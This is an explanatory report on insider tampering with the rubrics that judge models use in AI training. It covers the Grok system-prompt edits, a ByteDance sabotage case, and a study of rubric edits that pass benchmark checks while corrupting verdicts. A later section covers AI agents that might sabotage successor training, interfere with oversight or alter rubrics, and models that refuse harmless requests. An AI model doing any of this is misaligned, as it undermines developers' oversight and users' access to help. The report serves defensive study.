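# Insider Changes to the Grading Instructions Used in AI Training

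## How written grading instructions become a training signal

AI developers increasingly train language models on scores from a second language model, called the judge model. The judge follows written instructions that describe a good answer, and training makes the first model more likely to produce answers that score well. Anyone who can edit the instructions can therefore, in principle, influence how the finished model behaves. For one member of staff to do this without being caught, the edit must reach the training run and change the judge's scores, and the changed scores must then change the model.

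### From text prediction to AI feedback

In pretraining, the developer trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a very large amount of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions helpfully or decline dangerous requests. Developers train it to do both in post-training. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. In the next stage, training on feedback, the model writes its own answers and learns from ratings of them.

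At first the ratings came from people. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the standard method. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the reward model's score as the reward, adjusting the policy, which is the model being trained, to produce answers that score highly. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps the policy from producing gibberish that happens to score well.

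Human comparisons are slow and expensive. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from the company Anthropic, replaced some of them with a language model's judgments. For each comparison, the researchers gave this feedback model a conversation, two candidate answers and a written principle for choosing the less harmful answer, drawn at random from a list of 16. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers then trained a preference model, which is a reward model that learns from comparisons, on the feedback model's choices about harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. The rest of the pipeline was the same as with human feedback. A list of principles like this is now usually called a constitution.

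Many later pipelines leave out the preference model and use the judge's score as the reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) did this with about 117,000 user instructions. Because the judge had to grade every answer the policy wrote, judging took up four eight-processor servers, as many as the policy's own training. Direct scoring also means that the wording of the instructions affects each reward directly. In the 2022 design, any one principle affected the reward only through a preference model that had also learned from 15 other principles and from human labels.

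Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, show how written rules become a training signal in a small, current pipeline. They wrote a constitution of five rules, including honesty, avoiding harm and a preference for six particular cheeses, which served as an easily measured marker. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on synthetic documents about the rules and on answers that followed them. Then they ran 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each answer against the constitution and supplied the reward.

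### What the judge receives

A judge has only its own training and the text of the grading prompt to go on. That text usually contains:

- a role, such as impartial evaluator of an assistant's answers
- the rubric, which lists the criteria
- a scale, which may be a range of numbers, a yes or no, or a choice between two answers
- an output format, so that software can extract the verdict
- the user's question and the answer to be graded, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison

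*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) prints the full grading prompt for the family of open models of the same name, from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The rubric is the Swiss AI Charter, a constitution of 11 articles that runs to a little over two pages. After the charter, one sentence tells the judge, an open model named Qwen3-32B, to rate the response from 1 to 9 in light of those principles. The question and answer follow, and the prompt ends by telling the judge to reply with only the number, without thinking or explaining. The judge therefore leaves no written reasons for a reviewer to read later.

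The Apertus team computes the reward by averaging all nine possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, rather than using the digit the judge prints. If the judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the reward is 7.4. If a change of wording moved those probabilities to 55% and 45%, the reward would rise to 7.45, but the printed digit would still be 7. Fractional scores give training a finer signal, but they also allow shifts too small to change the printed digit to affect the reward.

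Hernández-Cano and colleagues surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter, and among respondents who took a side, agreement with its articles averaged 97%. The survey question quoted the articles but did not cover the scoring sentence, the choice of judge or the rule that selects which questions the judge sees, so the public support applies to only part of what determines the reward. The team checked the scoring separately by having a model make good answers progressively worse and testing whether the scores fell accordingly.

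Other pipelines use a different rubric for every question. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trains on HealthBench, a collection of health questions that each have their own criteria, with a whole-number weight for each criterion. Meeting a criterion raises an answer's score if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The judge rules on each criterion, and the weighted total is rescaled to give the reward. A single criterion with weight 10 counts for as much as five with weight 2, so a proper review of the rubric covers the weights as well as the wording.

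When there are thousands of questions, developers have a model write the rubrics too. In *MatrixReward* (2026), one model wrote three to five weighted rubrics for each of 2,560 questions, and a second model graded answers against them. With this setup, a person edits the prompt for the model that writes the rubrics. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a template for such a prompt. The criteria must be ones that a judge can mark individually as yes, partly or no, that overlap little, and that an answer cannot satisfy through padding or keyword stuffing. At the scale of MatrixReward, one such template would produce between 7,680 and 12,800 rubrics. Few reviewers would read them all, though they could read the template in minutes.

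### Judge version, weights and routing

The same grading instructions can produce different verdicts when the judge changes. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained models with Jev, a commercial safety judge that answers a fixed yes/no question about a response with a probability. They rescored 4,324 stored items with the newer of the two Jev versions in their study. The question was the same, but the newer version's verdicts differed from the older one's on 0.7% to 1.8% of items, depending on the dataset. The rescoring cost 14 US cents, which makes a strong case for doing it after every update, although a large judge that reasons at length before answering would cost far more.

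Most runs also combine several rewards. Lee and colleagues scored answers to harmful requests as one minus the probability of harm, and answers to other questions as one minus the probability of refusal. One variant added a helpfulness score for those other questions. How such rewards are weighted is a policy decision, because a heavier penalty for refusing makes the model more compliant even if the wording of every criterion stays the same.

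The training signal also depends on routing, the rule that decides which judge scores which training question. In the Apertus pipeline, Qwen3-32B first sorted questions into standard and ideologically controversial ones. The 380,537 standard questions went to an off-the-shelf reward model that did not use the charter. Only the controversial questions, which numbered 72,698 after additions from two other collections, went to the charter judge. The sorter was right on 73% of 800 human-labelled questions, which is better than it sounds because the human labellers agreed unanimously on only 52% of items. Still, these figures show that the boundary between the two categories is unclear, and the sorter's instructions help determine whether the charter applies to a question.

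Routing can also depend on the judge's confidence. In one set-up that Lee and colleagues tested, an answer went to a second, general-purpose judge whenever Jev's confidence fell below 93%. This threshold is a single number in a configuration file, and it determines how many verdicts each judge gives.

### Two ways to train on verdicts

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from pairs. For each question the judge marks one answer as chosen and one as rejected, and training minimises

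−log σ( β · [ log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the policy stays to that copy. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. DPO needs no reward model, and the labels are normally in a file before training starts.

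Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) grades fresh answers during training. The policy writes several answers to the same question, commonly eight, and the judge scores each. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every answer:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The Apertus team used a third method, which converts each score into a percentile rank among ten of the model's own answers. In all three methods, an answer's score matters only relative to the scores of other answers to the same question.

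Suppose a judge scores a group of four answers 8, 6, 6 and 4. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. Now suppose someone rewords one criterion and the judge gives the same answers 6, 6, 4 and 8.

| Answer | Original score | Advantage | Score after rewording | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +1.41 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 4 | −1.41 |
| D | 4 | −1.41 | 8 | +1.41 |

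Training was pushing answer D down but now gives it the full push up, while A, the former favourite, gets none. In a DPO pipeline that pairs the best answer with the worst, the label "A over D" would become "D over C". The change doesn't alter the average score or the spread, so a chart of mean reward at this step would show nothing unusual.

Under this formula, a rewording that makes the judge two points more generous to every answer does not change the advantages, because the average rises by the same two points. Small differences in score can count as much as large ones because the formula divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 6.2, 6, 6 and 5.8 give exactly the same advantages as 8, 6, 6 and 4. When the answers are otherwise about equally good, a slight bias in the rubric therefore determines the direction of training. Some developers leave out the division, so in their runs a slight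 bias has only a slight effect.

Real edits may not produce such a neat reversal, but *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports natural-looking edits that shifted a judge's preferences while its benchmark results held up.

### The reach of one text

A grading prompt governs every verdict in its part of the training run, and a change to it tends to move the scores of similar answers in the same direction. A human rater who mislabels on purpose has a more limited effect. This is data poisoning, which means altering training data or labels to change what a model learns. If the rater labels 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons in a training set, they can corrupt at most 1% of the labels, and other raters' labels on similar questions will counteract the false ones.

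| Pipeline | Text that people write | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Hernández-Cano and colleagues | Charter and scoring sentence | Scores for answers to 72,698 questions |
| Lee and colleagues | Two yes/no questions, on harm and on refusal | Rewards for 76,800 answers in a basic run |
| *MatrixReward* | One prompt for the rubric writer | Rubrics behind about 61,000 graded answers |
| *Constitutional AI* | 16 principles | About 6% of harmlessness comparisons per principle |

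The number of scores is even larger for Apertus. The team sampled ten answers per question from its own model, in addition to answers from other models, so one short instruction governed more than 700,000 scores.

How much of a training run an edit affects depends as much on which examples are graded with the edited instructions as on the wording of the edit. The charter judge handled about 16% of the questions in the Apertus preference data. Changing one of the 16 principles of 2022 would have affected about one in sixteen harmlessness comparisons and no helpfulness labels. For mathematics and code, developers often take the reward from a program that checks the result, without using a rubric.

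Routing also affects how selective the effect can be. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Khursheed and colleagues trained one openly, as an experiment, by presenting each harmful request in two forms. A helpfulness judge rewarded the model for complying when the request appeared as a mathematics problem, and the model lost reward for complying when it appeared in plain words. A rubric that applies in the same way to every question in its share of the run has no such split, so rewording it would more naturally produce a general bias in the model's answers.

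## What counts as an insider threat to grading criteria

An insider threat is the risk that people will use their legitimate access to an organisation in ways that harm it, whether through malice, carelessness or an honest mistake. *Defining Insider Threats*, an explainer from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, suppliers and former staff.

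Some specialists use the word more narrowly. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, which describes only a small minority of staff. They note that Britain's personnel security authority held a similar view for years but in 2023 adopted a definition that makes everyone with access an insider. The broad meaning suits grading criteria better because a careless edit to a rubric changes the rewards just as much as a malicious edit with the same wording.

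Harm is harder to establish for a change to grading criteria than for a deleted database, because two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a reworded criterion makes the model better or worse. It is usually easier to find out whether the developer's own rules allowed the change. In practice, the main threat is therefore that someone with legitimate access changes the rubric, weights, judge version or routing without the approval those rules require.

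### Intent and authority

The same edit can come about in very different ways:

| Case | Intent | Approval | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | To do the job correctly | Often given, but for a different text | An engineer loads last month's rubric |
| Well-meant change | To improve the model | None | A researcher rewords a criterion and skips review |
| Sabotage | To damage a project or employer | None, or obtained by deceit | An employee with a grievance makes the scores useless |
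| Recruitment or coercion | To serve an outsider, for money, belief or fear | None, or obtained by deceit | An employee tilts a criterion for a foreign agency |
| Stolen credentials | The thief's own aim | None | The log names an engineer who never made the edit |
| Executive order | The executive's aim | Depends on the company's rules | A manager has staff favour a business partner |
| AI agent | A misread task, a planted instruction or a goal that nobody gave it | Depends on its task and permissions | A coding agent alters a rubric while repairing a failed job |

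Comparing the old and new text will seldom show which case applies. Someone who skips review to fix a clumsy criterion and someone working for a foreign government could submit the same sentence. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-management company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that when the credentials are legitimate, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a hijacked account. SailPoint sells products for this problem, but his point holds for any log that records only accounts and actions.

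A thief using stolen credentials is, strictly speaking, an outsider, but the table includes this case because the pipeline treats the thief as the employee. Any control that relies on employees being trustworthy therefore won't stop the thief. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) opens with a fictional attack of this kind, in which Chinese intelligence officers phish engineers at an AI company and use the access to work out how to get poisoned data past the company's filters.

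Banerjee and Aarne consider governments the most likely to attack a model's integrity and insiders moderately likely, though the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. They are particularly concerned about executives, who can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews meant to check them. Junior researchers have less authority but work directly on training, and their actions attract less attention.

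An executive's order also shows that a change can be approved but undisclosed. A change is unauthorised if the person who made it lacked the approval that the developer's rules require. It is undisclosed if people who rely on the model, such as its users or regulators, do not know about it. Suppose a chief executive with the power to approve rubrics signs off one that favours a partner's products, although the company has promised impartial advice in its published constitution. The access log would show a properly approved edit, so someone independent of the chief executive would have to compare the grading prompt with the constitution to find the problem.

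The law is also unclear in some cases. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably bring other cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested that law against employees who use authorized access to subvert a model.

### Two unauthorised edits to Grok

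The best-documented incidents happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and involved the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. A system prompt contains standing instructions that a deployed model receives with each user's message.

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users reading its system prompt, which xAI had left open to them, found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports co-founder Igor Babuschkin's explanation that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. Babuschkin said that Musk had played no part and that the episode showed the system working as it should. In further posts on 23 February, quoted by the legal blog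 The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), he wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that he wished the employee had asked first.

By that account, the change was well-meant but unapproved, though the account comes from an interested party. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that people had been asking since soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or senior colleagues were interfering with its answers for political reasons. If a manager had asked for the edit, it would belong under executive orders, but outsiders have no way to check whether one did.

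The next incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok's account on X, the social network, started inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, including business software. xAI's statement, reproduced in full by VentureBeat, blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that someone had circumvented its existing code review for prompt changes. It promised three remedies:

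- publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change
- extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review
- a monitoring team working around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems miss

The Decoder reported that xAI had restored the earlier prompt. The company did not name the person responsible or explain how they got past review, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what happened to the staff involved. The motive is therefore unknown, and the edit could have been sabotage, a political act or a failed experiment. Grok generated replies blaming a "rogue employee", but these are not evidence because a chatbot has no independent information about who edited its instructions.

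Users caught the February edit by reading the instruction, and the May edit because the answers were so strange. Publishing the prompts helps users catch edits by reading them, provided that the published text is the text actually in use.

In July 2025 xAI itself changed Grok's instructions, telling the model to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Users accused the company of tilting Grok to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). An instruction to distrust the media could affect more answers than February's instruction about two named men. But a change's political slant does not determine whether it was an insider incident. The company made the July change, so it was a disputed policy rather than an unauthorised edit.

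### The ByteDance case

A case at ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, concerns model training more directly. Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training* describes an internal notice in which the company accused an intern, Tian Keyu, of writing and modifying code to attack a research project's training jobs in June and July 2024. The alleged motive was anger at how the team allocated resources. Tian denied wrongdoing and said another intern was responsible.

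ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 and later sued Tian for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, in the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing (Mo and Goh, 2024, Reuters). No judgment is publicly known. While the suit was pending, a paper on image generation with Tian as first author won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award* (2024). Whoever was responsible, Tian's standing as a researcher would not have been a warning sign.

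Rumours put the damage at tens of millions of dollars and the number of affected processors at more than 8,000. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated. It also said that the interference had not affected its commercial projects or its large models (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*). *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden triggers in AI models, cites the case as evidence that even junior insiders could pose a substantial threat. That is a fair reading if the allegation is true, but the alleged aim was to disrupt a colleague's or team's work, and nobody has suggested that the intern tried to change what a model valued.

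### How far the cases carry over to grading prompts

There appears to be no publicly known case of someone maliciously tampering with a grading prompt. The known error in OpenAI's rewards was an accident. The xAI incidents involved instructions that shape a model's behaviour but not its training. The ByteDance allegation does involve training, but not instructions about good behaviour.

An edit to a system prompt takes effect with the next message, and removing it ends the effect just as quickly. An edit to a grading prompt affects the model over many training steps, and users see the result only if the developer releases the model, by which time the developer may have changed many other things. Millions of people could see Grok's replies on the morning of 14 May, whereas normally only the developer's staff and software have access to a judge's scores during training.

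Correcting the mistake is also harder. Restoring the original grading prompt fixes future scores, but the policy keeps what it learned from the altered scores. To remove that influence reliably, the developer would have to return to a copy of the model saved before the edit and repeat the training. In a DPO pipeline, the labels already in the file would also stay wrong until someone regraded the answers.

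The Grok edits show that one employee at a major AI company could change a text governing its model's behaviour, and that by May 2025 the company had a review process that failed to stop a change. They do not show whether xAI protected its training code better or worse than that text. They also do not show that outsiders would notice a subtle edit, since neither edit was subtle. One instruction named two of the most famous people in the world, and the other made Grok bring up South Africa in conversations about software.

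The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened. Martin and Mercer warn that organisations underestimate insider activity because capable insiders hide it. A grading change would be easy to hide in a training run with many other changes. But the lack of a known case is not a sign of undetected attacks either, because an insider who wanted to embarrass a company or help a competitor would often have simpler options, including theft.

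AI companies have experienced theft by insiders. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage for copying internal documents to benefit the Chinese government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. The case supports the idea that AI staff may serve outside interests. It is weak evidence of how many would alter a model, which requires different access and makes the outside party wait for an uncertain result.

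### Motives and warning signs

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), the classic study of insider sabotage, was a joint project of the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University. It examined 49 attacks on computer systems in critical industries, most of them by people who had already behaved in a worrying way at work. FCW's *Revenge of the nerds* (2005) reports that a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute with a colleague, set off 92% of the attacks, and that revenge was a main motive in more than four out of five. Former employees or contractors carried out 59%.

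The selection of cases partly explains these results. According to the U.S. Secret Service release on the study, the researchers chose cases in which the insider's main goal was to sabotage the organisation or harm an individual. In a related study of financial companies, by contrast, 81% of insiders were after money, according to CU Times (2004). In 85% of those cases, someone else, such as a colleague, friend or relative, knew at least part of what was going on.

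In *Insider Threats*, the security writer Bruce Schneier raises a more basic objection. He points out that the sabotage researchers could study only attacks that somebody had noticed, and that a crashed network is much easier to notice than a quiet theft. The objection is even stronger for grading prompts, because an insider who biases a criterion wants the training run to finish normally. Such an attack would look nothing like most of the 49 cases.

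In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, Shaw and Sellers later proposed a model of how the risk builds up. A person brings certain predispositions to a job, comes under stress there and begins to behave in worrying ways, and the employer then responds badly or not at all. The ByteDance allegation fits this model fairly well, since it starts with a grievance over resources. Babuschkin's account of the February Grok edit doesn't fit, because an employee who thinks a change will help needs no grievance and may show no sign of stress.

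Even when warning signs exist, they are hard to act on. A study of 83 insiders in US defence, published by Small Wars Journal (2025), found that 65 (78%) had shown at least one of ten recognised indicators, but people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in only 32 cases. Figures based on known offenders also leave out the many harmless colleagues who behave in similar ways. If a laboratory had 1,000 staff, including one malicious insider, and 10% of the others showed an indicator, about 100 innocent people would come under suspicion. Even if the insider showed an indicator too, each suspect would have only about a 1% chance of being the insider.

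Martin and Mercer write that many established practices in personnel security have only a limited empirical basis, and that practitioners still struggle to find valid predictors. Narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk, but they are no basis for clearing or excluding an individual. Most known insiders became threats after they joined, so checks at hiring would have missed them.

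For AI laboratories, the research is most useful on grievances and departures. Ending access promptly when someone leaves would prevent many attacks like those in the 2005 study, and managers can respond to a dispute before it grows. The research is less useful on ideology, which Banerjee and Aarne list among insiders' motives alongside personal grievance and foreign recruitment. People who write grading criteria have to judge how a model should behave, so strong opinions are normal in that job, and arguing for a different rubric in a meeting is part of the work.

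Recruitment by foreign governments calls for checks that most technology companies lack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes AI companies as targets of insider recruitment and of applicants who get remote jobs by deception, and considers commercial background checks inadequate. It suggests security clearances or something similar for AI staff. Clearances could make it harder for a foreign government to place an agent in a laboratory, but they would not stop a loyal employee from editing a rubric without permission.

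### AI agents with access to the pipeline

An AI agent that can edit pipeline code has the same kind of access as an engineer. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that this makes it an insider, since the usual definition requires authorised access and harmful action but not malice. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, points out that several US government rules on insider risk refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes built on them may not cover AI agents. CISA's revised guide of September 2026 does not fill this gap, because its new material on AI, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, deals with the use of AI to manipulate or deceive.

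An agent might change grading criteria because it misread its task or followed an instruction that an outsider had planted in a file. An engineer might also tell it to make an improper edit, in which case the engineer is the insider and the agent is only a tool. Or the agent might act on a goal that its developers never intended. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists sabotaging the next generation's training among the covert actions that models might take inside a company. Banerjee and Aarne describe the same danger, in which a misaligned model passes its goals to its successor. They thought current models probably couldn't do this, but expected that models would be able to in the near future.

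The evidence for deliberate sabotage by agents comes mainly from experiments. Apollo lists tests in which models sabotaged work, gained access to restricted tools or interfered with oversight, but cautions that behaviour in a test designed to provoke it may not occur in ordinary use. An agent without hidden goals could still change grading criteria if it misread its task or had excessive permissions. For example, an agent told to get a failing training job running again could alter a grading prompt because the prompt was causing the failure.

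Research on human motives gives little help in spotting such an agent, because it has no career grievances or debts. But Martin and Mercer observe that evaluators can run large numbers of automated tests on a model, perhaps within a day, which they can't do with a human candidate. The results apply only to the version tested and the situations covered. A laboratory may also run many copies of the same model at once, so a flaw that the tests miss could affect every pipeline those copies are allowed to edit.

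## How rewording a rubric changes a judge's verdicts

A rubric edit is useful to an insider only if it changes the judge's verdicts and still passes the developer's checks. The usual check is a benchmark, a set of answer pairs in which people have already chosen the better answer. The developer runs the judge on these pairs and counts how often it picks the same answer. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding and colleagues tested whether an edited rubric could pass this check and still make the judge unreliable on other questions.

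### An attacker who can edit only the rubric

In this threat model, the attacker can change only the rubric, not the judge model, the questions or the answers it compares. The attacker also has a sample of human-labelled answer pairs from the benchmark and from a target domain, the kind of question they want the judge to get wrong. The developer checks the judge on the benchmark and assumes that the result carries over to the target domain, as developers often must because human labels are expensive.

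Ding and colleagues call the resulting failure rubric-induced preference drift. Let R be the original rubric and R′ the edited one. Agr(R, D) is the share of pairs in dataset D on which the judge, using rubric R, picks the same answer as a trusted reference, which in these experiments is the human label. Drift has occurred if two conditions hold:

Agr(R′, target) < Agr(R, target) − τ

Agr(R′, benchmark) ≥ Agr(R, benchmark) − ε

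The first condition is that agreement on the target domain falls by more than a margin τ. The second is that agreement on the benchmark falls by no more than a small tolerance ε, though it may rise. The definition requires only that τ be greater than zero, so a fall of half a percentage point would qualify. The size of the fall therefore matters more than whether an edit meets the definition.

### What the edits did to the judges

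An automated search had one model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite the rubric many times and kept versions that held up on the benchmark but did badly on the target. The judge was Qwen3-14B, a smaller relative of the judge in the Apertus pipeline, with its step-by-step "thinking" mode switched off. The original helpfulness rubric was a widely used one, and the original harmlessness rubric was written by people. These are the results on 1,000 pairs per dataset that the search had not used:

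| Benchmark | Target | Benchmark accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (helpfulness) | Chatbot Arena, real-world questions | 0.728 → 0.732 | 0.619 → 0.524 |
| UltraFeedback (helpfulness) | Chatbot Arena, creative writing | 0.728 → 0.721 | 0.591 → 0.545 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | RMB | 0.686 → 0.706 | 0.826 → 0.547 |
| Anthropic hh-rlhf (harmlessness) | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.674 → 0.691 | 0.698 → 0.627 |

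The largest effect was on RMB, where agreement with the human labels fell by 27.9 percentage points, which means at least 279 of the 1,000 verdicts changed from right to wrong. Benchmark accuracy rose by two points, so a reviewer who saw only that number would have thought the edit was an improvement.

The judge's accuracy fell by only 9.5 points on real-world questions, but it had started just 11.9 points above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The edit therefore removed about four-fifths of the judge's margin over chance, compared with about 86% of a much larger margin on RMB.

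The 27.9-point drop is unusually large. Ding and colleagues tested three more dataset pairs with the same judge, and target accuracy fell by 3.9, 3.2 and 1.6 points. The median drop across all seven pairs is 4.6 points. The smallest drop came from using RMB as the benchmark and PKU-SafeRLHF as the target, the reverse of the pair that produced the largest drop.

One changed verdict concerned the question "Do you cheat when playing games?" One answer denied cheating and explained that it would be unfair to other players, and the other only denied it. People preferred the first answer, as did the judge with the original rubric. The edited harmlessness rubric gave more weight to engaging as little as possible with a doubtful premise, and with it, the judge preferred the bare denial. The edited helpfulness rubrics gave more weight to directness, which favoured short answers over fuller ones.

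The edits also lowered the accuracy of judges that were not used in the search. On RMB, the same edited rubric reduced the accuracy of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, from 0.822 to 0.605, and that of DeepSeek-V3 from 0.731 to 0.543. When Ding and colleagues repeated the search with the smaller Gemma-3-12B, target accuracy fell by 1.1 to 21 points in all 12 combinations of judge and dataset pair. Replacing the judge model would therefore probably not fix the problem.

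In blind comparisons, DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-4.1-mini consistently preferred the edited rubrics to the originals, and human raters favoured them too. DeepSeek-V3's preference is weak evidence because it had written the edits. Each rater or group of raters made only 30 comparisons per setting, too few to measure the strength of the preference. Still, the ratings make it unlikely that confusing wording caused the judge's errors. They also suggest that a review checking only whether a new rubric reads well could miss edits like these.

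### Safeguards against the drift

Ding and colleagues tried three common safeguards on the rubrics they had produced. The first, adding a few examples of correct verdicts to the grading prompt, barely helped. The fall on RMB shrank from 27.9 points to 25.3, while the fall on creative writing grew from 4.6 to 5.1.

A majority vote of three judge models recovered only 0.1 to 3.7 points, which is unsurprising because all three received the same edited rubric. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on consensus. It found that making rubrics clearer brought judges into closer agreement with one another but not with people.

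The third safeguard required a rubric to also perform well on a second benchmark. For helpfulness, this roughly halved the fall, from 9.5 points to 4.3 on real-world questions and from 4.6 to 2.5 on creative writing. On RMB, the fall remained at 27.9 points, even though the edited rubric beat the original on both benchmarks. The researchers applied this test to rubrics from the earlier search, so the experiment does not show how well the safeguard would work against an attacker who knew about the second benchmark.

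A more direct check is to collect human labels for the kind of question the judge will grade in training. About 100 labelled pairs would be enough to reveal a 28-point fall. Detecting a five-point fall would take roughly 1,000 pairs, because the sampling error on a few hundred is nearly as large as the effect.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes another approach, which turns a rubric into a locked scoring specification and adjusts the judge's scores afterwards. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, rewording or reordering the criteria generally changed these scores less than it changed the scores of methods that rely on the raw rubric. Locking would protect an approved rubric from later edits, but it would also preserve any edit someone made before the rubric was locked.

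### Models trained on the changed verdicts

To test whether the changed verdicts would affect a trained model, Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 answer pairs from each dataset twice, once with the original rubric and once with the edited one. They then used DPO to train models of about two and eight billion parameters on each set of labels. For harmlessness, they started from "uncensored" versions of the models so that existing safety training would not hide the effect.

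Each trained model answered 1,000 new questions four times, and a reward model picked the best of the four. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the chosen answers. The table shows how often the larger model trained with the edited rubric beat its counterpart trained with the original. If the rubrics had been equally good, the figures would be about 50%.

| Training pairs | Test questions | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
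|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Target | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |
| Both | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |

The model trained with the edited rubric lost to the one trained with the original in every setting. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the edits, so it is not a fully independent judge, but separate reward models gave similar win rates of around 40% on the target questions. Training with the original rubric improved the models, whereas training with the edited one often failed to improve them or made them worse.

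The models' behaviour followed the new emphasis in the rubrics. In one case the researchers describe, the helpfulness model gave one-word answers where a short explanation would have been more useful. The harmlessness model refused harmless requests or answered them very briefly.

The worst result, 23.9%, was on benchmark questions, even though the edited rubric had raised the judge's accuracy on that benchmark from 0.674 to 0.691. This can happen because accuracy depends only on how many pairs the judge gets wrong, not on which ones. The judge gave the wrong verdict on 32.6% of pairs with the original rubric and 30.9% with the edited one. With these error rates, its verdicts under the two rubrics could differ on anywhere from 1.7% of pairs, if the errors overlapped as much as possible, to 63.5%, if they did not overlap at all.

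The direction of the errors matters too. The original rubric's errors might favour short answers as often as long ones, so that they largely cancel out during training. If nearly all of the edited rubric's errors favour short answers, they teach the model to be brief. A developer could detect this change by grading the same pairs with both rubrics and checking which verdicts changed.

Ding and colleagues trained each model with a single rubric throughout, so their results do not show whether further training with the original rubric would repair the damage. A survey of rubric research, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), nevertheless states that replacing the rubric afterwards cannot reverse the resulting behaviour.

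### How much drift ordinary editing causes

People often revise rubrics for good reasons, and some of those revisions also cause drift. Ding and colleagues measured this by comparing their targeted search with two other ways of rewriting a rubric. In one, the search aimed only to raise benchmark accuracy and used no target examples. In the other, a model wrote random variations that followed general guidelines for a good rubric.

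| Target | Fall after tuning on the benchmark | Fall after random rewriting | Fall after targeted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 1.5 points | 4.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Creative writing | 0.9 points | 2.9 points | 4.6 points |
| RMB | None (rose by 2.4) | 2.4 points | 27.9 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.7 points | 2.1 points | 7.1 points |

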